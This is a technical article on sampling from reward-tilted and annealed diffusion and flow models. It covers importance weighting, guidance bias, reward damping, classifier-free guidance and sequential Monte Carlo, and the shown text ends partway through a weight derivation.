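# Sampling from reward-tilted and annealed generative models at inference time with guidance and sequential Monte Carlo

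## Generative models, tilted targets and weighted samples

A generative model is a program trained on examples to draw new random samples that resemble them, such as images, sentences or the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. The examples come from an unknown distribution, and the model samples from a distribution p that approximates it. Users often want samples from a distribution that is close to p but different. Someone making pictures may want ones that match a prompt especially well, and a chemist may want the shapes a molecule takes at a lower temperature than that of the training data. Training a new model for each such target takes a lot of computation. Inference-time sampling instead aims to sample from the target distribution by changing only how a trained model generates. It combines two older methods, guidance and Monte Carlo correction. Guidance pushes samples towards the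 target as they form, while Monte Carlo correction weights the samples, copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights.

### How a diffusion model generates

Most of this work concerns diffusion models, which learn to undo the gradual addition of noise. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, builds them in continuous time. Let t run from 0, clean data, to 1, pure noise. A clean sample X_0 drifts and jitters according to a stochastic differential equation,

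dX = f_t(X) dt + g_t dB,

where f_t is a drift, usually a linear pull towards the origin, and B is Brownian motion. In a short interval h the sample moves by h f_t(X) and picks up Gaussian noise of variance g_t² h. For linear drifts the accumulated effect has a simple form, X_t = a_t X_0 + σ_t Z, with Z a standard Gaussian. The signal coefficient a_t shrinks as t grows, and in the common "variance-preserving" schedule a_t² + σ_t² = 1 throughout. By t = 1 hardly any of the original remains.

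Write p_t for the density of X_t. The score, s_t(x) = ∇ log p_t(x), points in the direction in which the density of the noised data rises fastest. It carries the same information as the denoiser, the average clean sample given a noisy one, and Tweedie's formula links the two:

D_t(x) = E[X_0 | X_t = x] = (x + σ_t² s_t(x)) / a_t.

The proof uses the fact that p_t is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on a_t x_0 for every possible clean sample x_0. Differentiating each Gaussian multiplies it by (a_t x_0 − x)/σ_t². By Bayes' rule, the score is then the average of this factor over the clean samples that could have produced x.

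Tweedie's formula also explains how to learn a score without knowing the density. We add noise σ_t Z, with σ_t known, to a clean example and train a network to predict Z from the noisy result x. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean of Z given x, which equals −σ_t s_t(x).

Generation runs the other way, from t = 1 down to t = 0. Start from Gaussian noise and repeat, for small steps h,

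x_{t−h} = x_t + h [−f_t(x_t) + g_t² s_t(x_t)] + g_t √h ξ,

with fresh Gaussian noise ξ each time. This is the reverse stochastic equation in discrete steps. The term −f_t undoes the drift, and the score term pulls the sample back towards denser regions. The procedure does not retrace the path of any particular noised image. With an exact score and vanishing steps, though, the samples at time t have density p_t, and at t = 0 they have density p. Halving the score term and dropping the noise gives an ordinary differential equation with the same densities at every t.

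*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) describes flow models, which learn the velocity field of such a noise-free equation directly. A sample starts as Gaussian noise and follows the velocity to the data. Autoregressive language models such as GPT generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it.

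### Three targets

The reward tilt is the distribution

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z_λ,

where r gives every finished sample a number, λ ≥ 0 is the tilting strength and Z_λ is the constant that makes the total probability one. At λ = 0 the tilt is p itself. Raising a sample's reward by one unit multiplies its relative probability by e^λ. Dandapanthula and Boffi list uses in image generation, where r may come from a network trained on human preferences about how well a picture fits its prompt, and in the design of drug molecules and proteins. Ordinary conditioning fits the same mould. If r(x) = log p(c | x), the log probability of a label or prompt c given x, then λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule and the tilt is the conditional distribution p(x | c).

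The annealed distribution is p(x)^β / Z. With β = 2, an outcome that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. The name comes from physics, where a system at temperature T has density proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), with E the energy and k Boltzmann's constant. Raising this density to the power β divides the temperature by β. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason for annealing in *DriftLite*, which is that high-temperature data are easier to obtain, so one trains on them and anneals afterwards. *Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* (2025) takes alanine dipeptide, a small molecule used as a standard test, from 1200 K to 300 K, a total exponent of β = 4.

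The geometric average of two models is p_1(x)^{1−β} p_2(x)^β / Z. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh et al., 2025) treats it as the intended target of classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making image generators follow a prompt. Here p_1 is the model without the prompt, p_2 is the model with it, and β is usually well above 1; the paper gives 7.5 as the default for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. The exponent on p_1 is then negative, which penalises images that are likely under the unprompted model. Guidance mixes the two models' scores in the proportions 1−β and β at every noise level, which does not sample the geometric average exactly. Guidance methods more generally have this bias.

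These targets are closely related. By Bayes' rule, p(x)^{1−β} p(x | c)^β is proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^β, so the target of classifier-free guidance is a reward tilt with r(x) = log p(c | x) and λ = β. Annealing is the geometric average with a flat p_1. Tilting and annealing can also be combined in the target p(x)^β exp(λ r(x)), which is used by Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026) in *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* and by Ren and colleagues.

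### Where the exponential comes from

Plenty of other functions of r would favour high reward. The exponential is special because it solves an optimisation problem. Measure the distance of a distribution q from the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q/p)], which is never negative and vanishes only when q = p. Now look for the q that maximises

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p),

the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the model. Substituting the formula for p_λ into the definition of the divergence gives

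KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z_λ,

and rearranging,

E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p) = (1/λ) log Z_λ − (1/λ) KL(q‖p_λ).

Only the last term on the right depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when q = p_λ. The reward tilt is therefore the unique best compromise between high reward and closeness to p, and λ controls how strongly departures from p are penalized. Without the penalty, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward samples, however unlikely they are under p.

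In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call the two factors of the tilt "naturalness" and "high functionality", which is fair if the reward is good. The derivation takes r as given. If r has flaws, a large λ favours samples that exploit them as strongly as samples of real quality, as Lu warns.

The same compromise applies to whole generation paths. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) write the objective for a sampler with an extra push added to its drift. The divergence is then the average squared size of the push divided by twice the noise variance, added up over time, so a push of a given size adds more to the divergence when the sampler injects less noise.

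### Weighting samples from the wrong distribution

The tilt has an explicit formula, and the model supplies as many samples from p as anyone cares to pay for. The obvious way to combine them is importance sampling. Draw x_1, …, x_N from p and give each the self-normalised weight

w_i = exp(λ r(x_i)) / Σ_j exp(λ r(x_j)).

Normalizing the weights to sum to one cancels the unknown Z_λ. The weighted average of any function over the samples estimates the function's average over the target and converges to it as N grows.

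Annealing is harder because its unnormalised weight, p(x)^{β−1}, depends on the density, and a diffusion model supplies only scores. Integrating along the noise-free equation recovers log p(x), but Wen and colleagues point out that doing this for every particle at every step takes a lot of computation and adds numerical error.

The usual measure of a weighted sample's quality is the effective sample size, ESS = 1/Σ w_i² for normalised weights, or (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² for unnormalised ones. It equals N when all N weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, relate ESS to a property of the two distributions, ρ = E_p[g²] / E_p[g]², where g is the unnormalised weight, here exp(λ r(x)). ESS/N is approximately 1/ρ, and for any function bounded by 1, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 4ρ/N.

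Users who want samples rather than averages can resample by drawing N new particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Particles with large weights tend to be copied several times and those with small weights tend to be dropped, after which all weights are set equal. Skreta and colleagues use systematic resampling, which places N evenly spaced pointers along the cumulative weights with one shared random offset. If the weights are already equal, this keeps every particle exactly once. Resampling only copies existing particles, so when a few of them carry almost all the weight, a state known as weight degeneracy, the new set consists almost entirely of copies of those few.

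### A one-dimensional example

Let p be the standard Gaussian N(0,1) and let r(x) = x. Completing the square,

exp(−x²/2 + λx) = exp(−(x−λ)²/2) · exp(λ²/2),

so the tilt is N(λ,1), the same bell curve moved λ to the right, and Z_λ = exp(λ²/2). No target could look more harmless. For the weights, E_p[g] = exp(λ²/2) and E_p[g²] = exp(2λ²), which gives ρ = exp(λ²). The ESS as a fraction of N therefore tends to exp(−λ²).

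| λ | ESS fraction | ESS from 10,000 samples | Draws from p per draw above λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 741 |

The reason is that half of the target's probability lies above λ, but at λ = 3 an average of only one in 741 draws from the model falls there (last column).

The same calculation applies in higher dimensions because it depends only on the distribution of the reward under p. If rewards over the model's outputs are roughly Gaussian with variance v, the ESS fraction is about exp(−λ² v). If x has 100 independent coordinates with unit variance and the reward is their sum, then v = 100. A tilt of λ = 0.3 then shifts each coordinate by less than a third of a standard deviation, but gives the same ESS fraction as λ = 3 did above. Annealing also becomes harder as dimension grows. For a d-dimensional standard Gaussian, a formula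 in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives ρ = (β/√(2β−1))^d, which at β = 2 is 1.15 in one dimension and about 1.8 million in a hundred. Real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The ESS arguably overstates how many samples are needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that the required number is roughly exp(KL(target‖p)) when the logarithm of the weight does not fluctuate too much under the target. For the shifted Gaussian, this is exp(λ²/2), or about 90 at λ = 3, where ρ is about 8,100. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the KL-based count can never exceed ρ, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The two differ because ρ averages squared weights, which a few rare and enormous values dominate, while KL averages the logarithms of the weights.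 Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that fewer than about ρ samples will fail in certain limits, but their proof requires the weights to be fairly concentrated under the target, and in this example that condition fails once λ passes about 0.83. At λ = 3, the right number seems to lie between the two counts, since 90 draws will most likely contain nothing above 3. Both counts grow exponentially in λ², so plain reweighting eventually fails under either one as λ increases, though sooner under ρ.

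The ESS can also be too high, because it is computed only from the samples drawn. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a proposal that is uniform over N points and a target that puts about half its mass on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. If N is a million and we draw a thousand samples, the special point is almost always absent, so every weight is equal and the ESS is 1,000 even though half the target's mass is missing. A high ESS is therefore only weak evidence that the samples represent the target, although a low one reliably indicates a problem.

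### Moving samples, and moving the target slowly

Weighting never moves a sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo does. It applies a random move over and over, chosen so that the target is invariant: a sample that already follows the target still follows it after the move. The move that matters most here is the Langevin step,

x′ = x + h ∇ log π(x) + √(2h) ξ,

for a target π, a step size h and fresh Gaussian noise ξ. It needs only the gradient of the log density, which for a reward tilt of clean data is s_0(x) + λ∇r(x) and for an annealed target is β s_0(x). At finite h the step is slightly off. For the target N(0,1) Lu computes a long-run variance of 2/(2−h), so h = 0.2 gives 1.11 instead of 1. An accept-or-reject test after each step removes this error, but the test needs a ratio of densities, which a plain score network lacks. Nor does invariance guarantee speed: a chain can sit in one mode almost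 indefinitely if an energy barrier, a stretch of very low probability, separates it from the next.

Combining weights and moves works much better than using either alone. In the λ = 3 example, the tilt can rise in nine stages of 1/3 each. Going from N(0,1) to N(1/3,1) leaves an ESS fraction of exp(−1/9), about 89%, and so does every later stage, provided that the particles entering it are samples from the previous stage's distribution. If the particles stay put between stages, their nine weights multiply back to exp(3x), the same weight as in a single step. They have to move between stages, by Langevin steps or otherwise, so that each stage starts from fresh positions.

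A diffusion model already moves its samples at every step from noise to data, and its noise levels form a natural sequence of stages. In the example, adding noise to the tilted target N(λ,1) under the variance-preserving schedule gives N(a_t λ, 1). At t = 1 this is almost indistinguishable from the model's starting noise, and as t falls its mean moves smoothly to λ. A sampler that follows this path can push, weight and resample its samples a little at each noise level, instead of covering the whole distance from p to the target with a single set of weights.

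## Guidance and why it misses the target distribution

Guidance adds a term to a diffusion model's drift so that the samples follow the target instead of p. For a reward tilt, one such term would make the samples follow the target exactly, but calculating it requires too much computation for a real model. The common approximations produce samples from other distributions, often much narrower than the target.

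### The exact push

Suppose we could draw clean samples from the tilt p_λ and add noise to them up to level t. Their density would be

p_{λ,t}(x) = (1/Z_λ) ∫ p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) N(x; a_t x_0, σ_t² I) dx_0.

By Bayes' rule, p(x_0) times the Gaussian factor equals p_t(x) p(x_0 | x), where p(x_0 | x) is the distribution of the clean samples that could have produced x. Therefore

p_{λ,t}(x) = p_t(x) h_t(x) / Z_λ, with h_t(x) = E[exp(λ r(X_0)) | X_t = x].

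The function h_t is the Doob h-function. It measures how much exponentiated reward the unguided model can still expect from the state x. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log p_{λ,t}(x) = s_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x).

A reverse process with this score generates p_λ for the same reason that the ordinary one generates p. The extra drift required is g_t² ∇ log h_t(x) in the stochastic sampler and half that in the noise-free equation.

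In the earlier example, with p = N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the clean sample given a noisy x follows N(a_t x, σ_t²). Then log h_t(x) = λ a_t x + λ² σ_t²/2, and its gradient, the push, is λ a_t at every x. Adding this to the score −x gives −(x − a_t λ), which is the score of N(a_t λ, 1), the tilted distribution noised to time t.

The argument also holds only if the starting noise carries no information about the finished sample, so that h_1 is constant and the usual Gaussian start remains correct. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that for flow models only a "memoryless" noise schedule ensures this, and its noise level diverges near t = 1. Practitioners therefore use schedules with less noise. For a Gaussian base and a quadratic reward, these schedules shift the mean too little and leave the variance too large, even with the exact h_t.

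### Approximating the h-function

Computing h_t(x) means averaging exp(λ r) over many clean samples at every step, and each sample takes a partial run of the model. The substitute that needs the least compute evaluates the reward once, at the denoised estimate D_t(x), and replaces log h_t(x) with λ r(D_t(x)). The guidance term is then the gradient of this quantity, which requires differentiating through the network. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler, et al., 2026) proves that the substitute is wrong at some x whenever exp(λ r) is not constant and has a maximum that the model's samples can reach. If the denoiser outputs a sample that attains this maximum, the substitute sets h_t(x) to the maximum, but the true average over a spread-out set of clean samples is lower. Near the end of generation, the clean samples vary little, so the error is small.

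A second approach keeps the average but replaces p(x_0 | x) with a Gaussian centred on D_t(x). Geyfman and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data distribution has two modes at ±μ and the likelihood peaks at zero. If the modes are far apart, the clean samples compatible with x = 0 lie near the modes, where the likelihood is low, but samples from the Gaussian fall between them, where the likelihood is highest. Drawing more samples from the Gaussian does not correct this error.

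The plug-in estimate uses k real samples from p(x_0 | x):

ĥ_t(x) = (1/k) Σ_i exp(λ r(X_0^(i))).

It then differentiates log ĥ_t with respect to x, through the procedure that produced the samples. The average ĥ_t is unbiased, but its logarithm is not, and the bias is worst at k = 1, where the logarithm simply cancels the exponential. For a smooth reward, the average push is then g_t² λ ∇E[r(X_0) | X_t = x]. Expanding the exact quantity in λ shows what is missing:

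log h_t(x) = λ E[r | x] + (λ²/2) Var[r | x] + …

One-sample guidance keeps only the first term. If the base is Gaussian and the reward is linear, the variance of r given x is the same for every x, so the missing terms have no gradient and the plug-in estimate is exact for every k. With the reward −|x−a|², the variance grows with the distance from a, so its gradient points away from a. The exact push toward a is therefore gentler than the one-sample push, because a state far from a still has some chance of finishing near it.

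Takakura and colleagues use the first term alone as a method, "steepest guidance". They prove that λ g_t² ∇E[r | x] is the push that best trades reward against divergence from the model over the next short interval, if guidance then stops. Its estimate is unbiased because it contains no logarithm, but even the exact push does not produce the tilted distribution.

### Overshoot within one mode

Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the consequences for a base N(μ, σ²) and the reward −|x−a|². The exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2λσ²/(1+2λσ²) of the way from μ to a and leaves a variance of σ²/(1+2λσ²). With one-sample guidance in the noise-free equation, the fraction becomes

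√(πλσ²) exp(−λσ²) erfi(√(λσ²)),

where erfi is the imaginary error function, and the variance becomes σ² exp(−2λσ²). For σ² = 1 the formulas give:

| λσ² | Mean pull, exact | Mean pull, one sample | Variance, exact | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

When λσ² exceeds about 0.854, the pull is above 1, so the average sample lands beyond a, the point of highest reward. Each step uses a fresh draw, and Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the noise from these draws averages out as the steps shrink, while the bias remains. Running the stochastic sampler with the same average push reduces the error, but at λ = σ² = 1 a similar calculation gives a pull of 0.86 and a variance of 0.25, so the pull is still too large and the variance too small.

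In this Gaussian case, the reward gradient at the denoised estimate equals the average one-sample push, so the table also applies to guidance that uses this gradient. Flow-map look-ahead, which evaluates the reward at the endpoint of the noise-free path, avoids the overshoot but still shrinks the variance exponentially in λ.

Increasing k reduces the bias slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi bound the distance between the k-sample and one-sample output distributions by a constant times √(log k). The k-sample push differs from the one-sample push by a weighted average of k Gaussian draws, which cannot exceed the largest draw, and the largest draw grows like √(2 log k). Going from k = 8 to k = 1,000 less than doubles the bound. They conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many samples. This is right for states far from a, where the bias grows in proportion to the distance from a and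 soon exceeds any correction of this size. But the distance in the theorem depends on the worst-placed samples, so it gives little information about how fast the bulk of the distribution improves.

Their remedy, reward damping, costs nothing extra. Let v_t be the variance of the clean sample given the noisy one, which for the Gaussian base is σ²σ_t²/(a_t²σ² + σ_t²). The exact push is the average one-sample push divided by 1 + 2λv_t, so replacing λ with

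λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t)

restores the correct mean and variance. At λ = σ² = 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength as the sample becomes clean. A smaller constant λ does not have the same effect. Lowering it to 0.55 gives the right variance of 0.33, but the pull is then 0.77 instead of 0.67.

The correction is exact only for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For other data, σ is a tuning parameter, and σ = 0 turns damping off. In two-dimensional tests with Gaussian mixtures, damping restored a spread close to that of the tilted distribution, including when the components had unequal weights or correlated coordinates. With a two-peaked reward, it only partly corrected the narrowing.

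Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture, and undamped guidance raised it by removing the welder that the prompt asked for. With a reward for blueness, it erased an artist and her candles in one picture and the orange of a fox's fur in another. With ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, it failed to split the scene in two as the prompt instructed. Damped guidance kept these elements and still produced high-reward pictures, and it did at least as well as k = 8 with an eighth of the computation per step. The comparison rests on four images per setting, judged by eye. The implementation also rescaled every gradient to unit length, so λ no longer meant what it does in the formula. The pictures are good evidence that damping reduces exploitation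 of the reward, but they cannot show that the damped samples follow the tilt.

### Choosing between modes

A tilt also changes how much probability each mode holds. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at ±μ, with a reward of −R for x < 0 and 0 otherwise. Under the tilted distribution, a sample is non-negative with probability 1/(1+e^{−λR}), which approaches 1 as R grows. Under plug-in guidance, this probability is exactly 1/2 for every finite k and every R. The reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient, and therefore the guidance term, is zero at almost every sample.

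A flat reward is an extreme case, and plug-in guidance fails on it partly because it differentiates r. The expected reward E[r | x] varies smoothly with x even when r is a step, so an estimator that weights samples by their reward would detect the difference. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred in the positive half, plug-in guidance did favour the correct mode. But the problem can also arise with rewards that are not steps. At low noise, a sample from p(x_0 | x) usually lies in the same mode as x, so a distant mode hardly affects a small-k estimate however high its reward, even though its weight in the exact h_t grows exponentially with that reward.

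A simple remedy is best-of-n, which runs the sampler n times independently and keeps the result with the highest reward. In the two-bump example, it picks the higher-reward mode with probability 1 − 2^{−n}, because it fails only if all n runs end in the other mode. In simulations with λR = 5, this probability was 0.502 for a single guided run, 0.931 for the best of 4 and 0.996 for the best of 8, compared with 0.993 under the tilt. The number of runs acts as a second strength setting and can also overshoot the tilt. Matching the tilt requires n = log₂(1+e^{λR}), which is about 7 at λR = 5. At λR = 1, the tilt puts only 73% of its probability on the higher-reward mode, but best-of-8 still returns that mode 99.6% of the time.

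On a two-dimensional checkerboard with 18 filled squares and a reward that peaked at one point, guidance made the samples too spread out, the opposite of its error in the single-mode case. The total variance of the samples was 0.457 under the exact tilt, 1.930 with one-sample guidance and 1.397 with k = 8. Too many samples stayed in squares far from the peak, which added more variance than any narrowing within each square removed. Damping combined with best-of-n produced samples much closer to the exact tilt.

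For FLUX.1, a vision-language model scored how clearly a picture of a diner showed a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". Dandapanthula and Boffi report these mean scores from 20 images per method:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guided, k = 1 | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, k = 8 | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

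Undamped one-sample guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. When we took the best of 16 samples, guidance made no detectable difference, and choosing among starting seeds accounted for nearly all of the improvement. However, we tested only one prompt, and the best-of-16 result comes from a pool of 20 images, so it depends on a handful of them.

### Why following intermediate scores fails

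Classifier-free guidance needs no reward network and no look-ahead. By Bayes' rule, its mixture of the unprompted and prompted scores is the unprompted score plus a push:

(1−β) ∇ log p_t(x) + β ∇ log p_t(x | c) = s_t(x) + β ∇ log p_t(c | x).

For the intended target, p(x) p(c | x)^β, the exact h-function is E[p(c | X_0)^β | X_t = x]. The mixed score corresponds instead to E[p(c | X_0) | X_t = x]^β, which applies the power after taking the average. The two functions agree at β = 1, and Geyfman and colleagues prove that at other positive exponents they differ somewhere unless p(c | x) is constant. But their gradients can agree if the functions differ only by a constant factor, as they do for a Gaussian with a linear log-likelihood. Multiplying any correct guidance term by a strength factor causes the same error.

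The mixed score is nevertheless the true score of a sequence of distributions, q_t(x) ∝ p_t(x)^{1−β} p_t(x | c)^β, which ends at the target. It seems natural that following these scores should produce these distributions. It would if each q_t were a noised version of q_0, because the reverse process undoes the addition of noise and nothing else. But raising to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then raising to a power. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, calculate the discrepancy. The density q_t obeys the usual noising equation plus an extra term,

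−½ g_t² (V_t(x) − E_{q_t}[V_t]) q_t(x), where V_t(x) = β(β−1) |∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)|².

From noise to data, this term adds probability where the two scores differ more than average and removes it where they differ less. The guided drift only moves samples, so it cannot add or remove probability in this way. For the noise-free sampler, Jiang and Ma prove that the output density is proportional to the target multiplied by exp(−½ ∫ g_s² V_s ds), with V_s evaluated along the path that leads to x. Guidance therefore under-samples points whose paths crossed regions where the scores differ strongly. The same reasoning applies to other hand-made sequences of distributions, such as p_t(x) exp(λ r(x)), whose scores are easy to compute but which are not noised versions of the tilted distribution.

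Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solve a Gaussian example exactly. The unprompted data follow N(0,2) and the prompted data N(0,1), so the target at guidance weight β has variance 2/(β+1). The stochastic sampler instead produces a variance of (2 − 2^{2−2β})/(2β−1), and the noise-free sampler produces 2^{1−β}. At β = 7.5, the variance is 0.235 for the target, 0.143 for the stochastic sampler and 0.011 for the noise-free one. The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but here their variances differ by a factor of 13.

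Bradley and Nakkiran also explain why noise helps. A guided stochastic step is equivalent to a noise-free step on the prompted model followed by a Langevin step towards q_t with exponent 2β−1 in place of β. The Langevin step partly corrects the distribution at each noise level, but a single step is too short to correct it fully.

Guidance can miss the target even when the target does not depend on β. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) consider two classes that occupy separate intervals, [−α₂, −α₁] and [α₁, α₂]. For the right-hand class c, p(c | x) is 1 throughout the right-hand interval, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Yet they prove that, as the guidance strength grows, nearly all samples from the noise-free sampler concentrate near α₂, the edge farthest from the other class. The two classes overlap at high noise, and the guided score keeps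 pushing a sample away from the other class long after it has reached the right-hand side.

For two unit-variance Gaussians at ±1, they show that almost all samples land beyond √(β−1) once β is large. The target moves much more slowly as β grows. At β = 101, it peaks near 2.5, while √(β−1) is 10.

In the interval example, the path swings beyond the edge of the data and then comes back. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small score error beyond the edge prevents the return, so the samples end up outside the data. They suggest using the largest guidance strength at which the path does not swing out and back. Strong guidance also causes damage in image generation. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows saturated colours and lost detail at strength 10 on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, and a vehicle missing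 much of its structure at strength 20.

Papers disagree on how far the one-dimensional theorems extend to higher dimensions. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in high dimensions and finds that samples crowd at the edge only for "surface" classes, those on the outside of the arrangement. In the one-dimensional case with two classes, both are surface classes. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) proves that guidance recovers the correct conditional distribution for high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, because it acts while the sample is settling on a class and has no effect afterwards. In lower dimensions, the same analysis shows that guidance overshoots the mean and reduces the variance. Image data need not resemble well-separated Gaussians, and *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) reports that large image models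 lose more diversity as guidance gets stronger, though the loss stays bounded.

Changing the guidance strength over time reduces the damage. Jiang and Ma note that a constant β concentrates the correction in the noisiest steps, where g_t² is about a hundred times larger than in the cleanest ones. Their schedule weakens guidance in the noisiest steps, as reward damping does, and also near the clean end, where score errors matter most. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, it reduced saturation and improved the trade-off between diversity and fidelity at high strengths, though it still does not sample from the target q_0.

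### Estimators that converge

Geyfman and colleagues ask for consistency, which means that the estimated push approaches the exact one as the number k of clean samples per step grows. The plug-in estimate already has this property, provided that the samples really come from p(x_0 | x). They add a version that needs no gradient of the reward:

∇ log p_{λ,t}(x) ≈ Σ_i w_i (a_t x_0^(i) − x)/σ_t² / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(λ r(x_0^(i))).

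In terms of the denoiser, this replaces the average clean sample with a reward-weighted average. This is importance sampling inside every step, so it degenerates when a few weights dominate. With k = 1, the weight cancels, so the average guidance is zero. Takakura and colleagues find a large bias in an equivalent estimator on the Gaussian base with linear reward, where the differentiated plug-in estimate is exact. At small k, neither estimator is better in every case.

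With many samples, the gradient-free version performs well. Geyfman and colleagues tested it on five inference problems with known answers, training a classifier to tell the guided samples from true ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. The gradient-free estimator averaged 0.527 at its best settings, the gradient-based one 0.681, and the reward gradient at the denoised estimate 0.803. Extra computation improved the two consistent estimators but generally not the others. These problems had formulas for p(x_0 | x), so sampling from it took almost no compute.

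A real diffusion model has no such formula, and drawing k samples at each of N steps takes about kN²/2 network evaluations. Geyfman and colleagues reduce this to a multiple of kN with a one-step generator that denoises, adds fresh noise and denoises again, which they call a heuristic. They tested it on 100 reconstructions of black-hole images from radio-telescope data, measuring accuracy as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Guidance at the denoised estimate reached 25.86 in 24 seconds per sample. The new estimator reached 25.36 in 48 seconds with k = 128, 26.10 in about 3 minutes with k = 512, and 27.08 in roughly 6 hours with k = 65,536. Accuracy on a single true image does not test whether the spread of the samples is right, so the evidence for calibration comes from the five small problems.

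### When guidance is still a sensible choice

Plain guidance is accurate when the tilt is weak compared with the remaining uncertainty. In the Gaussian table, the errors at λσ² = 0.1 are about 0.02 in both the pull and the variance. The bias also stays small when the log-likelihood or reward is roughly linear over the range of plausible clean samples, because the variance of those samples then adds little to the gradient.

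Many users do not need samples from the target distribution. Someone who wants one attractive picture that fits a prompt may prefer samples narrower than the tilted distribution, and Geyfman and colleagues accept that calibration is secondary for natural images. For this use, damping and best-of-n with a small n are safeguards that add little compute. In the FLUX.1 tests, an unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds, a guided one 11 to 23, and a guided one with k = 8 between 37 and 76, so a few extra seeds take no longer than the better gradient from k = 8. For scientific inference, where the spread of the samples serves as the error bar, a variance of 0.135 instead of 0.33 is a serious mistake.

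Inexact guidance is also useful, as long as its bias is corrected. In the shifted-Gaussian example at λ = 3, plain reweighting failed for lack of samples above λ, and even crude guidance would put many there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* that the importance weight needed to remove the bias can be computed from the random steps of the guided path, whatever guidance was used.

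## Sequential Monte Carlo for reward tilts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs N guided particles in parallel and incrementally corrects guidance errors with importance weights at each noise level. Even crude guidance works if N is large enough for some particles to reach the regions where the target distribution concentrates.

### The algorithm

The method needs a twist, a computable approximation to the Doob h-function. Write u_t(x) for the logarithm of the twist, with u_0(x) = λ r(x) on clean data and u_1(x) = 0 on pure noise. The choice in between is free, and it defines a path of intermediate targets

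π_t(x) ∝ p_t(x) exp(u_t(x)),

which starts at the model's noise and ends at the tilt. The method also needs a push b_t(x), which may be ∇u_t(x), some other guidance term or zero. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use these steps:

1. Draw N particles from the Gaussian noise at t = 1 and give each a weight of 1.
2. Move every particle one step of length h towards the data with the guided sampler. The distribution of this move is the proposal.
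3. Multiply each particle's weight by an incremental weight, which compares the move's probability under the target with its probability under the proposal.
4. Compute the ESS. If it has fallen below a threshold, often N/2, resample the particles and give every copy the average of the old weights.
5. After resampling, optionally refresh the copies with a Markov chain step that leaves the current π_t invariant.
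6. Repeat from step 2 until t = 0.

Resampling discards particles and adds randomness, so the threshold delays it until the weights become uneven. Each copy then receives the average weight instead of a weight of 1, which preserves a running estimate of the normalising constant Z_λ.

The refresh step separates particles that resampling made identical. Because it leaves π_t invariant, the weights stay as they are.

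### The weight of one guided step

An unguided step from x draws the next position x′ from a Gaussian with mean m = x + h[−f_t(x) + g_t² s_t(x)] and variance g_t² h in every direction. The push moves the mean to m + g_t² h b_t(x) and leaves the variance alone. The guided sampler therefore produces x′ = m + g_t² h b_t(x) + g_t √h ξ, with ξ standard Gaussian noise. Dividing the unguided density at x′ by the guided one gives

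−‖x′ − m‖² / (2g_t² h) + ‖x′ − m − g_t² h b_t(x)‖² / (2g_t² h) = −g_t √h ⟨b_t(x), ξ⟩ − ½ g_t² h ‖b_t(x)‖²

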